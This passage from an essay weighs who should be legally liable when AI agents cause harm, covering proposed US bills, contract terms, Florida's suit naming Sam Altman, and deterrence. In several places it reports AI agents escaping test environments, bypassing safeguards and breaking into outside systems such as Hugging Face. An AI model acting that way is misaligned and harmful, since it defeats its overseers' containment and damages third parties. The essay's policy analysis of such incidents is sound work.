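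US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed something similar in 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable in some cases without proof of fault, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A company that only used the system could often ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. That might help the booking company, but it would also release the people who chose the agent's permissions, unless the plaintiff could show that they were independently liable.

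### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Some developers are trying to shift liability to their customers, even as lawmakers try to make developers more liable. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest agent developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

This has some merit because the booking company, unlike the developer, knows which database is live, chooses the credential and can keep a backup. If it has to pay for deletions, it has a strong reason to choose the credential carefully and keep a backup.

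But the customer cannot retrain the model or find out what the developer learned in testing. If customers pay for every mistake, the developer has less reason to reduce them, which follows from Lemley and Casey's argument about penalties that fall on someone else. Customers could switch to a more careful developer, but only if they can tell which one that is. A small company will also find it hard to negotiate different terms.

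Such a contract also binds only the companies that agree to it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that these terms "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may look closely at a party that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled. In the earlier example, the clinics never signed the developer's terms, so they could still sue the developer. The terms might then help the developer recover its 30,000 dollars from the booking company, depending on their exact wording. Even if they do, the phrase "solely responsible" can't determine who owes the clinics an explanation.

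### Whether the law reaches a named person

Most of these measures are aimed at companies, and only a few would reach an individual.

| Law, suit or bill | Who would answer | A named individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Whoever intentionally entered the computer | Yes, but only if someone meant the break-in |
| California's suit | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | No |
| Florida's suit | OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Yes |
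| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Possibly |
| AB 316 | Any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI | Only if the plaintiff sues one |
| Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers | Rarely |

Florida has gone furthest, with its Attorney General seeking to hold Altman personally liable for harm he allegedly caused Floridians through reckless and wilful conduct. The state sued on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and the original complaint is about ChatGPT, including its effects on minors. By November, Florida was also asking for a temporary injunction and alleging that developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or done something similar.

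Murphy says his bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". But the operators and developers it covers will usually be companies, which cannot be imprisoned. To send an executive to prison, a prosecutor would have to show what that executive knew and failed to do, which raises the problem of many hands again.

Naming Altman, the chief executive, is attractive because everyone knows who he is and because it avoids blaming a junior engineer the way the Uber driver was blamed. He could presumably have stopped the tests, and he had the standing that Champagne and Tonkens require. Whether he meets the other conditions for fair naming depends on facts nobody has established, such as whether he knew staff were disabling safeguards. If he did not know, he should still explain why the decision to disable them never reached him, but the person who made it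 has more to answer for.

Mondaq's note gives practical advice that would help to identify that person. It recommends that companies record each decision to reduce safeguards before carrying it out, along with the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and the staff who approved it. The record is meant to protect the company against a charge of recklessness, but it would also show who knew about the risk and accepted it, so it would come close to being the record of a named person. For a test like OpenAI's, whoever signed it would probably have set the agents' scope and been able to cancel the run.

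A draft of Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require companies that provide agents to link each one to the identity of its human operator and give users clear controls for granting and withdrawing permission, according to CyberScoop. Warner formally introduced a version of the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. Such a link would let Hugging Face know whom to contact, but it would not show whether the operator had chosen the agent's powers or could have refused the job.

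### Whether company liability restores restraint

Hawley predicts that developers will "pay a little bit more attention" to training their agents once they know they will be liable. This applies to companies the argument that fear of punishment deters people.

Damages and penalties can deter a company even if nobody in it fears prison, because the company can compare costs. Suppose stronger isolation for a test costs a developer 2 million dollars in work and delay, and reduces the chance of an escape from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If an escape would cost the developer 10 million in damages and penalties, the isolation saves it 0.8 million on average, which is less than the isolation costs. If an escape would cost 50 million, the isolation saves 4 million on average and is worth buying.

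Company liability works better than personal punishment in one respect. A company can rebuild its test environment, hire people to monitor the agents and delay a release, while an engineer who fears punishment may be able to do none of these. Uber, for example, made the changes to its braking and added the second safety driver as a company.

The size of the penalty, though, depends on how a court counts violations. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to 10,000 dollars for each violation. If a court applied that maximum to 80 escapes, the total would be 800,000 dollars, which a large developer would hardly notice. If it counted one violation for each of a million users, the total would be 10 billion dollars.

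The cost must also affect the people who make the decisions. A research manager whose promotion depends on finishing a test by Friday may not care much about a settlement his employer pays three years later. The company can change that by making safety part of how it judges him. Otherwise, company liability leaves him with about as little to fear personally as before, and it does little to restore any inhibition people lose when a machine acts for them.

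OpenAI says it has already slowed development and held back a model. No court had ordered it to pay anything over Hugging Face, so bad publicity, the prospect of lawsuits and its own staff's alarm may all have contributed. As with Uber, one company's example is not enough to establish how much of the restraint came from the law.

Liability could also make companies less honest, for the same reason that fines made pilots reluctant to report mistakes. California built its case partly on what OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, and two of the victims might never have learned of them otherwise. A developer that expects to be sued for every break-in it admits has a reason not to search its records. Chris Painter, METR's president, urged senators at a hearing in September to get more information about such incidents to the public.

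Lawmakers could punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already makes it an offence for a self-driving company to withhold safety information. A similar rule for agents could require a developer to search its records after a test, tell any victims of a break-in within a few days and name the person who approved the test. Prosecutors could then charge an executive for deliberately hiding a break-in, without having to show that the agent intended it.
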